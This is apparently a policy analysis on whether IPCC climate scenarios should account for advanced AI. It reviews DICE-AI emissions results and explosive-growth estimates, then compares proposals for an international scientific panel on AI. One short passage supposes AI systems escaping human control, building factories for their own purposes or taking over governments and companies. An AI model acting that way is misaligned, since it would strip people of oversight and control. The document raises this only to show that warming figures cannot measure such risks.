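### Abrupt change in the Earth system

The IPCC does assess sudden breaks in nature. In the agreed outline for AR7, Chapter 8 of the Working Group I report is about abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely events that would have a large impact. A tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly, as in the collapse of a large ice sheet. The chapter is to cover how fast such changes could happen, whether they could be reversed, whether one might set off another and what early warnings there might be.

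Researchers studying abrupt climate change have more evidence to work with than an economist studying a technological break would. The outline lists observations, models, Indigenous and local knowledge, and evidence from past climates. The evidence from past climates matters most for this comparison, because the climate has changed abruptly before under the same physical laws that apply now, and researchers can check their models against what happened. Economists have no earlier case of AI transforming the world economy to check a model against. People, unlike ice sheets, also react to forecasts. If a government expected AI to cause an upheaval, it might restrict the technology, and the forecast would then turn out wrong.

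There is a good reason to treat climate tipping points and a technological break differently, but the difference is one of degree. The outline also calls for a discussion of the limitations of the evidence on tipping points, and some researchers think climate science still neglects the most catastrophic outcomes. The IPCC evidently does not leave a subject out of its reports just because it is unlikely or poorly understood. Apart from the mandate, the main obstacle to assessing a technological break is that much less research has been published on it.

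### The scenarios made for AR7

For AR7, climate modellers are now running the seven scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues described in April 2026. The scenarios' assumptions about growth and technology are as follows.

| Scenario | Path of emissions | Growth and technology |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policies | SSP3; low-carbon technology develops slowly |
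| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then down to net zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP5; high growth and rapid technological development |
| Medium | Climate policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2; technology may continue to improve |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then down to net zero CO2 by 2100 | Mostly SSP2; cutting emissions becomes cheaper |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | Net zero CO2 around 2070, with some removal of CO2 from the air |
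| Very Low | Warming peaks as close to 1.5°C as plausible | Rapid spread of clean technology, within limits of feasibility |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming peaks higher, then returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | Very large and rapid expansion of CO2 removal |

None of these scenarios involves a jump in growth within a few years. High-to-Low comes closest, because it combines high growth with fast technological progress, but the progress continues over decades and cuts emissions sharply only after mid-century. In the low scenarios, the modellers limited how quickly clean technology and CO2 removal could expand. In High, technology improves less than hoped, and the rapid fall in the cost of renewable energy may end, possibly because some regions run short of materials for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

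The modelling teams were free to use other storylines. They kept the SSPs, whose population and income figures had recently been updated, largely because the numbers already existed and the teams could put them into their models in the time available. According to *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), several models produced a version of each scenario, and the organisers picked one as the standard. The seven standard versions come from seven different models, so differences between any two of them reflect the models as well as the storylines.

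Van Vuuren and colleagues state a rule against "large discontinuities" only for the period after 2100, where they use simple assumptions to extend each scenario to 2500. They do not use integrated assessment models for those centuries because society and the economy become too uncertain for the models to be of much use. A technological break could create that much uncertainty many decades earlier.

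The growth paths in the scenarios also leave out the economic effects of climate change, even though the IPCC was set up to assess such disruption. Researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects, and would count the damage twice if the scenarios already included it.

The new scenarios cover a narrower range of emissions this century than the previous set. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the old highest path implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Emissions in the 2020s have also already exceeded many of the old low paths. The new scenarios lead to warming of between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C by 2100, although the IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* adds that warming could still exceed 4°C because of uncertainty about the climate.

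The change at the top of the range shows that even a technology that improves gradually can quickly alter what experts find plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the future may fall outside their range and encourage other groups to try different assumptions about society and the economy. Some researchers want those assumptions to include advanced AI.

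## The case for including advanced AI in climate scenarios

The IPCC could include advanced AI in climate scenarios under its existing mandate. It could treat AI, like population or trade, as a factor that shapes emissions, economic growth and society's capacity to cope with a warmer climate. Until recently, it had very little research of this kind to cite.

### A driver missing from the storylines

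*Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs, the storylines behind most climate scenarios. It warns that AI has probably reached an inflection point and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. If this is right, adding the electricity demand of data centres to the existing storylines would not be enough, because a technology that changed incomes, jobs and education at the same time would change the storylines themselves.

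Amy Luers and colleagues made a related appeal in *Nature*. According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Will AI help or harm the planet?*, they found that AI's direct effect on emissions was still small but that its energy use could soar, and they asked scientists, policymakers and technology companies to develop scenarios together.

The gap extends beyond AI to digital technology in general. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, point out that the storylines do not explicitly mention digital technology, apart from one brief reference in SSP5. They find the same gap in the thousands of SSP scenarios reviewed for AR6. Where the SSPs specify technological progress, it is mostly in energy.

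Fan and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 commentary, tried to fill part of this gap. They took a UN index of digital infrastructure, skills and online public services, and found that income per person, research spending and population explained how the index changed in 62 countries between 2003 and 2020. They then projected the index to 2050 under each storyline. In SSP3, the storyline of regional rivalry, 45% of the people in those countries still live with relatively low levels of digital technology by mid-century.

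The method is useful for studying inequality between countries, but it cannot represent a technological break. It projects how growth makes countries more digital but leaves out any effect of digital technology on growth. Fan and colleagues list artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, among the things that could undermine their results, and they call for separate research on breaks with past trends.

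*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint, argues that AI may bring technological risks before many effects of climate change arrive, which could alter the relative value of near-term and long-term climate research. It uses three broad scenarios of AI development to explore what this might mean for the field. It does not recommend any single response, but considers changes to how climate researchers communicate, how universities train graduate students and how the field works with AI safety researchers. Although this advice is for researchers, it is relevant to what the IPCC will have to assess.

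AI could also affect society's capacity to respond. In Tech Policy Press, Felippa Amanta and Charlie Wilson of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute link AI risks such as misinformation and malicious use to climate policy and the institutions that make it. For example, a government that can't persuade voters that a flood warning is real will find it harder to adapt. The influence could run the other way too. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a forum post, describes how the collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe could absorb the continent's money and political attention for decades, possibly while countries were racing to build the best AI. These mechanisms are plausible, but so far researchers have mostly listed them without measuring them.

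### Adding AI to a climate model

Economists have gone further in measuring AI's effects on growth and emissions. The most detailed attempt builds on William Nordhaus's DICE, one of the simplest integrated assessment models. DICE treats the world as a single economy run by an imaginary planner. Every five years the planner decides how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time.

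Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE and called the result DICE-AI. In both models, the economy outside the AI sector follows this equation:

output = technology × capital^γ × labour^(1 − γ)

Here γ, which is 0.3 in the original model, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In DICE-AI, AI raises output in two ways. It speeds up technological progress, although each advance takes more AI than the last because new ideas become harder to find. It also automates tasks, which raises γ.

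AI has three more effects in the model, all of them on the climate side:

- AI hardware and data centres emit more CO2 per dollar of capital than other equipment does, counting the emissions from making them.
- AI applications cut emissions across the whole economy at no extra cost, by up to 10%.
- AI helps people adapt, for instance through better forecasts and flood warnings. If it reached its full potential, the damage from 3°C of warming would fall from 3.12% of world output to 1.81%. Ye and colleagues assume that it gets halfway there by 2050.

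The model projects two futures with added AI. In the slower one, AI resembles earlier information and communications technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year from the middle of the century. In the faster one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth rises to 4.1% a year by 2100. Without the added AI, growth declines to 1.8%.

Ye and colleagues had little direct evidence for the faster future, so they based it on the three industrial revolutions since the 18th century, which they estimate multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. They chose values that would make AI multiply it by about 2.3.

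The table compares the results. "Low abatement" means a world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year, to only about $43 in 2100. The "optimal tax" is the carbon price that makes people best off according to the model. GtCO2 stands for billions of tonnes of CO2.

| | DICE, no added AI | Slower future | Faster future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
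| Yearly emissions in 2100, low abatement | 61.8 GtCO2 | 76.2 GtCO2 | 111.1 GtCO2 |
| Warming by 2100, low abatement | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Peak warming this century, optimal tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Optimal tax per tonne in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Share of AI's benefits lost to climate costs, low abatement | – | 21% | 27% |
| Share of AI's benefits lost to climate costs, optimal tax | – | 4% | 1% |

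Under low abatement, AI adds 0.1°C of warming in the slower future and 0.8°C in the faster one. People are still better off with AI in both. Before counting climate costs, its benefits are worth a permanent rise in consumption of about 8% in the slower future and 87% in the faster one.

### What drives the extra warming

In the slower future, AI's own computing adds 9.9 GtCO2 a year by 2100, and the larger, more automated economy adds 12.8. AI applications then cut the total by about a tenth, the most that Ye and colleagues allow.

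That ceiling is based on published estimates, including those in *Green and intelligent* (2025), in which Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimate that AI will cut emissions by 13.7% to 24.1% by 2035 in the sectors they cover. For AI to add nothing to emissions, its applications would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28% in the slower future and 90% in the faster one. The most optimistic published figure is just below the first number and far below the second. The conclusion that AI is a net polluter under weak climate policy is therefore much better supported for the faster future than for the slower one.

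In the faster future, the economy adds 21.2 GtCO2 a year by 2100 and computing adds 40.4, which is roughly what the world now emits from fossil fuels. The computing figure is the least convincing in the study, because it depends on climate policy staying weak all century and on the carbon intensity of AI equipment falling no faster than that of the rest of the economy from 2050. Data centres run mainly on electricity, which Ye and colleagues themselves describe as easier to decarbonise than most of the economy.

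*Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, another preprint, finds by contrast that digital and AI applications in transport and buildings pose about five times as large an emissions risk as data centres and other infrastructure. The two studies divide up emissions differently, and the second looks mainly at the decades before 2050, so they do not directly contradict each other. But modellers do not yet agree on where most of AI's emissions would come from.

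They agree more about the direction. The preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* used experts' estimates of AI's effects in a different integrated assessment model. Total CO2 emissions up to 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI effects to 1.4% below it, depending on how much AI grew and what governments did. In that study too, AI could raise emissions more than it could lower them.

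### What climate policy changes

In DICE-AI, a carbon tax makes more difference than any of AI's contributions to cutting emissions. In the faster future, the optimal tax reduces climate costs from about a quarter of AI's benefits to about 1%. It also brings net emissions to zero by 2100, whereas in the original DICE the optimal policy still leaves 23% of emissions in place.

Climate policy also encourages investment in AI, even though AI pollutes. In the faster future, the planner invests 5.1% of world output in AI in 2100 under low abatement. The share rises to 12.7% under a policy that limits warming to 2°C, because AI earns more in a less damaged economy.

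*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) also accounts for AI's potential to speed up growth. MIT Sloan (2026) summarises its conclusion as qualified optimism that the world could still hold warming below 2°C with a meaningful carbon price, incentives for efficiency and renewables, and honest disclosure of AI's effects.

Even the optimal tax allows an unsafe 3.3°C of warming in the faster future, because the planner weighs climate damage against the cost of preventing it. Actual governments also do not set a single world carbon price, so the low-abatement results may be closer to what would happen. That possibility is a good reason for the IPCC to want this kind of research.

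### How fast the faster future is

Ye and colleagues call their slower future conservative and their faster one aggressive. In the estimates they survey of how much AI will add to productivity, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.5% to 0.7% in total over a decade, while others expect up to one or two percentage points every year. For the slower future, Ye and colleagues used half of Acemoglu's central estimate, before counting the effects of automation. The resulting growth falls within the range of the SSPs, while growth in the faster future exceeds that of every SSP.

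Some researchers consider far higher growth rates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that pushes growth to 20–30% a year, and estimated about an 80% chance that it would arrive this century.

| Scenario or estimate | Yearly growth | Time to double |
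|---|---|---|
| DICE, no added AI, in 2100 | 1.8% per person | 39 years |
| DICE-AI, slower future | 2.1% per person | 33 years |
| Average answer in an expert survey cited by Davidson | 2.1% per person | 33 years |
| DICE-AI, faster future, in 2100 | 4.1% per person | 17 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% in total | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | Over 30% in total | Under 2.6 years |

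Ye and colleagues call growth in their faster future "explosive", but Davidson would not. Davidson contrasts explosive growth with a "standard story", which includes the view that growth might rise to about 4% a year.

The equation above explains why DICE-AI produces no faster growth. Davidson's main argument for explosive growth is a feedback loop in which more output funds more AI systems, which in turn produce more ideas and more output. The loop becomes explosive only if AI can replace human workers almost completely. DICE-AI caps γ at 0.34 in the slower future and 0.4 in the faster one. With γ at 0.4, doubling capital raises output by only 32%, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could do all the work, γ would approach 1 and doubling the machines would double output. Ye and colleagues therefore exclude growth of tens of per cent a year when they set up the model,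 so their results are not evidence that such growth is unlikely.

Whether they were right to exclude it is disputed. Every respondent in the survey Davidson cites thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But nobody asked them about explosive growth or prompted them to think about advanced AI, and they did not consider themselves specialists in such long-range forecasts. Davidson also lists serious objections to expecting explosive growth: 30% growth far exceeds anything on record, research brings diminishing returns, and a few tasks that AI cannot do might hold back everything else. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

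In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot five published AI futures. These range from modest growth to an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) and human extinction. They say the futures differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. Those models are already well behind current ones. They fear that explosive growth would be catastrophic for the environment because the scale of activity would overwhelm any gains in efficiency.

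Besides very fast growth, DICE-AI leaves out several ways AI could cause harm. It has no income distribution, so it cannot represent unrest caused by mass unemployment. AI in the model can only help people adapt, which excludes the misinformation and weakened institutions that Amanta and Wilson describe. The model also cannot represent a loss of control, because AI is a kind of capital that the planner always directs.

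### Whether such scenarios are worth having

Modellers do not know many of the numbers they need. In DICE-AI's faster scenario, even the rate at which ideas become harder to find is an assumption. But modellers handle the same problem with other new technologies by asking experts and testing a range of values. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* lists academics, researchers from campaign groups and people from the technology industry among the experts who informed the paper's estimates.

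Leaving AI out does not avoid the problem either. The growth forecast in DICE comes from surveys of experts, some of whom study the economics of AI, so the original model probably already includes some effect of AI, but nobody can tell how much. In DICE-AI the assumption is at least visible, so a critic can change it and rerun the model. The exercise is still reasonable when the parameters are poorly known, as long as little confidence is placed in the results.

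A more practical worry is that adding AI would create too many scenarios for the most detailed climate models. Three AI futures combined with the seven scenarios for AR7 would make 21, but modellers would not have to run them all. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers the main possibilities for AI with five scenarios, although it looks only a few years ahead. In Rylander (2024), *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Henrik Carlsen, the lead author of the 2024 commentary, suggests another option, a database of influencing factors that researchers could combine to suit each question.

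Most AI futures would also leave emissions within the range that climate modellers already study. In DICE-AI, warming ends at 3.5°C in the slower future, about the top of the range for AR7, and only the faster future, at 4.2°C, is clearly above it. Climate modellers might therefore need only one additional high scenario, while economists could explore the other AI futures with models that use less computing power.

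The danger of false precision is more serious. A figure such as 0.8°C looks like a measurement, but it depends on the assumption that AI will multiply growth about as much as past industrial revolutions did. Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to show the uncertainty, but varied only three quantities, all about AI's emissions and its help with adaptation. Their range leaves out uncertainty about growth, which they describe as deeper.

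The results depend heavily on how much damage warming is assumed to do. In the slower future with low abatement, climate costs cancel 21% of AI's benefits in the main version of the model. With two other published damage estimates, the figure is 5% or 106%, and at 106% the world would be worse off with AI than without it.

IPCC authors could report such results in the panel's calibrated language. They could rate the evidence as limited, write that AI would probably raise emissions if it sped up growth and climate policy stayed weak, and leave out the decimal places. DICE-AI does not model energy separately, so it would probably have failed the checks for the AR6 scenario database, which required energy figures, but authors could still cite the paper in a chapter.

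### AI as a driver of climate risk and AI as a danger in itself

Even a much better version of DICE-AI would only show how AI affects the climate. A future in which AI caused human extinction in 2040 would appear in a climate model as a sudden fall in emissions, with less warming than in most other futures. If AI systems escaped human control and built factories and power stations for their own purposes, emissions might soar. If they took over governments and companies but left the economy much as it was, emissions might hardly change. In all three cases, the amount of warming would be almost no guide to how bad the future was for people.

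The remedies differ as well. A carbon tax would remove most of the climate costs of AI in both DICE-AI futures, but it would do nothing to keep AI systems under human direction.

Climate researchers can work out how much warming would follow if AI raised economic growth to 4% or 30% a year, but they have no special knowledge of how likely AI is to do so or to escape control. Those judgements depend on what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests and how well their safeguards work, and most of the people who study these things work outside climate science.

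## The case for a separate scientific panel on AI

In October 2023, about two weeks before the first international summit on AI safety, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for a new body to tell governments what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. They argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that lawmakers did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Suleyman had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was then running another, Inflection AI. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google.

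Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out principles for the panel's design in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven signatories were Suleyman; Schmidt; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the text; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; and the historian Philip Zelikow.

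### What the 2023 proposals kept and dropped

The panel would report regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what risks they posed to safety and security. It would leave other questions about AI to other organisations. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and other researchers to staff and lead it, and they ruled out diplomats and political appointees.

The panel would follow the IPCC in having an international membership, summarising existing research instead of doing its own, and not making policy. Suleyman and Schmidt thought these limits would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

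Neither proposal gives governments a vote on the panel's findings, and under the Carnegie proposal the panel would be independent of political interference. In this respect the panel would resemble the small advisory group of scientists that came before the IPCC and never gained much standing.

The proposals also add tasks that the IPCC does not have. The panel would estimate when AI might reach particular milestones, whereas climate researchers usually decline to say how probable their scenarios are. It would help produce measures of AI progress where none existed, which is hard without some original research. It would also receive detailed information from companies, and the Carnegie text calls for it to protect their intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing that information. IPCC authors, by contrast, must let reviewers see any unpublished source they use.

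The signatories left funding, governance and protection from political controversy for later discussion.

### Other versions of the idea

Earlier in 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four possible institutions, one of which was a Commission on Frontier AI. The other three would set safety standards, spread access to AI and carry out safety research. The Commission would be intergovernmental and would cover both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI. It would need a "clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers.

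Ho and colleagues were unsure that the Commission would work. They noted that the IPCC's latest physical science assessment drew on 14,000 papers, while there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The Commission might therefore have to encourage research by holding conferences and publishing lists of open questions. They concluded that the Commission might fail to build a consensus, especially if it aimed for broad political representation, and that less formal advisory panels might suit such a fast-moving field better.

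Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, compares an IPCC for AI with a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. A CERN for AI would gather researchers and computing power in one place to study advanced systems. CERN succeeded partly because its founders were neighbouring countries with shared values, its convention kept it out of military work, and several members closed their own physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI, which they see as a source of military and economic advantage. An IPCC for AI would require much less of them, since experts would only meet from time to time to assess research done elsewhere.

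Frazier would not copy the IPCC's funding model, though. About 25 countries fund it voluntarily, and when the United States stopped paying in 2017, the IPCC lost $2 million, nearly half its yearly operating costs. Frazier also does not expect AI experts, who have plenty of well-paid alternatives, to work unpaid for weeks or months as IPCC authors do.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad report every few years with heavy involvement from governments, and independent academics would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a single panel with a council of 40 states. The council could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, but any state on it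 could add a dissenting footnote.

The proposal least like the IPCC involves no governments. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, would give the task to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He argues that existing reports summarise the evidence, but that no established process for AI policy gets scientists to agree on what it means. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

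He suggests starting with technical questions that policy depends on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether governments should regulate a model according to the computing power used to train it. The Biden administration set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but some researchers consider computing power a poor guide to risk.

| Proposal | Who would write the assessments | Governments' say over the text |
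|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI Safety | Experts from research, business, government and civil society | None mentioned |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific experts | Possibly line-by-line approval, if legitimacy is the main concern |
| IPCC for AI | Experts from around the world | Some control, as in the IPCC |
| Two reports: the UN one | Scientists together with governments | Approval, as in the IPCC |
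| Two reports: the independent one | Independent academics | None, though governments might endorse the questions |
| UN panel with a council of states | Experts without ties to industry or government | Changes by a two-thirds vote of the council |
| NeurIPS process | AI researchers | None |

### The argument from shared facts

The proposals differ a good deal in design, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

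1. Governments lack independent information about AI.
2. Companies hold most of the information there is.
3. Governments that accept the same facts find it easier to agree on what to do.
4. The IPCC shows that an international panel can establish such facts.

There is good evidence that governments lack information about AI. Pouget and colleagues report that nobody systematically collects or publishes data on what current systems can do and how they affect people. Frazier compares the situation with the early decades of the car, when regulators learned about dangers mainly from accidents. Insurers later developed crash tests, and regulators used the results to improve safety standards. A few governments are now better informed about AI than they were in 2023. By August 2024, ten countries and the European Union had committed to setting up AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced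 systems. But Pouget and colleagues expected that most countries would not have one for the foreseeable future.

The claim about companies is also well supported. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15. The share of people with new doctorates in AI who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% by 2022, when over 70% went to industry. The post also cites a review which found that major developers publish almost nothing about the effects of their systems.

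Much of what AI companies know is unpublished, which makes a panel more useful but also harder to run. A panel that relied on published research would miss this knowledge, and voluntary disclosure might produce only flattering results. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the safety institutes, could collect company data and remove sensitive details. They also mention legal reporting requirements as one way to get accurate data, though governments would then need some regulation in place before the panel could advise them well on regulation.

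The third premise, that shared facts help governments agree, is the most important. Pouget and colleagues say that a shared scientific understanding was a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but that it does not guarantee cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a treaty on AI, cites the same argument. Ho and colleagues add that governments may have to act on some AI risks before any harm occurs, which is difficult when experts do not agree even roughly on how the technology will develop.

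Suppose two governments would both accept limits on advanced AI if they believed it might escape human control, but only one of them believes it. A panel that both trusted could make an agreement possible. It would help much less if both governments already understood the danger and still thought a lead over their rival was worth the risk. A panel could even make agreement harder if it showed that advanced AI would bring a large military advantage, because governments might then race to build it.

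Consensus may also be hardest to reach on the gravest risks. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He concedes that the IPCC's need for agreement has tended to favour expected outcomes, for which there are numbers, and may have played down extreme ones. The post on the OECD's website suggests the more modest aim of agreeing on what nobody yet knows. Even that would help a government that hears one expert predict catastrophe and another dismiss it.

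### What the IPCC contributed to climate treaties

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. Frazier cites a judgement that the report played a "pivotal role" in creating the convention. Bommasani links all six IPCC assessments to high-level climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

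The sequence of events is weak evidence that the reports caused the treaties. When the UN endorsed the IPCC in 1988, it asked the panel to suggest elements for a possible climate convention, so some governments already had a treaty in mind. The reports probably gave negotiators a common account of the science, which they now rarely dispute. This is evidence that a panel can establish shared facts, but much weaker evidence that governments then act on them, since global emissions have risen a good deal since 1990.

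The IPCC's first report had about a hundred authors, fewer than twenty of them from the Global South, yet governments around the world accepted it. Frazier suggests that one explanation is that governments had created the IPCC and overseen the report. Frazier thinks a report on AI by a similarly unrepresentative group would get a much worse reception today, and that leaving governments out would give them more reasons to ignore it. If Frazier is right, the 2023 proposals for an International Panel on AI Safety dropped one of the features that made the IPCC influential.

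### The ozone, biodiversity and radiation panels

Ozone policy is the hardest case for the argument from shared facts. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate*, points out that they agreed to ambitious rules while the science was still uncertain, whereas climate negotiations achieved much less despite a large scientific consensus. Grundmann concludes that ambitious policy does not require consensus, although the people who designed the IPCC assumed that it did. In a later paper, *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann also questions whether policymakers need scientists to speak with "one voice".

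The history of ozone does not show that scientific assessment is useless. Robert Watson, who led international ozone assessments in the 1980s and later chaired the IPCC, was among those who worked for a single assessment. Gibson (2015) describes an interview in which Watson explains how people came to believe that ozone policy needed one. Negotiators can also share an understanding of a problem that includes its uncertainties. Pouget and colleagues' claim about a precondition is consistent with the ozone case if "shared understanding" means something like this, but not if it means a settled consensus.

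Ho and colleagues list the Scientific Assessment Panel among their models. That panel works under the Montreal Protocol, so it could not have produced the original agreement. Its example suggests that a panel can help governments carry out and revise a treaty they already have, but no comparable treaty on AI exists.

Ozone may be a poor guide to other problems. According to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, ozone and climate scientists who met in Washington to discuss the lessons of ozone for climate policy decided that CFCs were a special case, because only a few companies made them and industry could develop substitutes. AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build the most advanced systems. But it is closer to fossil fuels in that governments and investors expect far more from it than anyone expected from CFCs, and a government that gave it up would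 have no obvious substitute.

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has a structure much like the IPCC's but is more flexible. Pouget and colleagues describe how it forms working groups as needed and dissolves them afterwards. It makes more formal use of outside views and can draw on indigenous and local knowledge, as well as reports that have not been peer reviewed. Governments approve its summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Ho and colleagues recommend copying its "Conceptual Framework", which gives researchers from different fields a common vocabulary. This would help in AI, where even the word "risk" means different things to different researchers. However, the flexibility has had drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues say that IPBES became less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review advised it to engage important stakeholders more.

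The UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, does not need governments to approve its reports. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, and the UN General Assembly acknowledges the results. Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids questions about safety standards and economic benefits and has only 31 member countries. A panel on AI would deal with a field that changes every few months and that governments consider vital to their economies and armed forces.

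### The proposers' interests

Three of the seven people who signed the Carnegie text were running or had run companies that build AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* has eleven authors, of whom three worked for Google DeepMind, one worked for OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI. A sceptic could say that the Carnegie proposal suits such companies, because the panel would protect their intellectual property and have no power to regulate them. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted lawmakers to learn more before they rushed into "over-regulating", and a company could support a panel simply to delay new rules.

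Companies could also try to influence the findings. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC but expected it to face pressure, because AI developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

The sceptic's point justifies examining the proposals carefully, but it does not refute them. Companies would also have to give up some secrecy about their systems. Support for a panel extends well beyond the industry. Frazier is a law professor, and Pouget and colleagues drew their recommendations from a workshop held by a think tank and a university.

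Morse and colleagues offer the most detailed safeguards. Their main expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a company or government, or who earns significant consulting fees from one. Companies would have a separate advisory council, which could comment on drafts and add footnotes if its members were unanimous. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include at most three people with ties to industry. These rules would make it hard for companies to control the text, but would also keep many of the best-informed people off the main committee. Former employees could still serve on it, and Morse and colleagues do not specify what should happen if they hold shares in their old company.

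The safeguards Bommasani suggests for NeurIPS are weaker. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and that industry is well represented among its leaders and attendees. He responds that NeurIPS already manages conflicts of interest when it reviews papers. But NeurIPS can't avoid a conflict involving its main source of funding by handing the work to someone else, as a reviewer can with a paper.

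## How the two existing international AI assessments work

Governments have set up two international assessments of AI but, unlike at the IPCC, they do not vote on the wording of either. The International AI Safety Report is an expert report on the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. It grew out of the November 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) is newer, broader and more formal. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report that July.

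### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report at the request of the countries at Bletchley. The report is not based on a treaty or UN resolution. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report, the secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Staff of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Quebec, also work in the secretariat.

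Its publication dates have been tied to the summit schedule. An interim version came out about six months after the Bletchley summit, and the UK government said then that the final version would draw on evidence from industry and civil society. The UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* records that the full first edition appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the summit in India. If governments stopped holding these summits, the report would lose its usual deadline and much of its audience.

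According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a writing team of more than 30 people drafted the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, industry, civil society and an Expert Advisory Panel. The industry reviewers came from 18 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate".

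Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one adviser for the 2026 edition. The 29 include China but not the United States. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had nominees from 30 countries. The advisers provide "technical feedback only", so a government that dislikes a sentence can ask its nominee to object, but the nominee has no vote to remove it. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

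According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Not requiring agreement makes it easier to bring together people who disagree. For example, the writers include Tom Davidson, who takes explosive growth from AI seriously, and the senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, who expects only modest gains. But readers can't assume that all 29 governments, or even all of the hundred or so contributors, have accepted the report.

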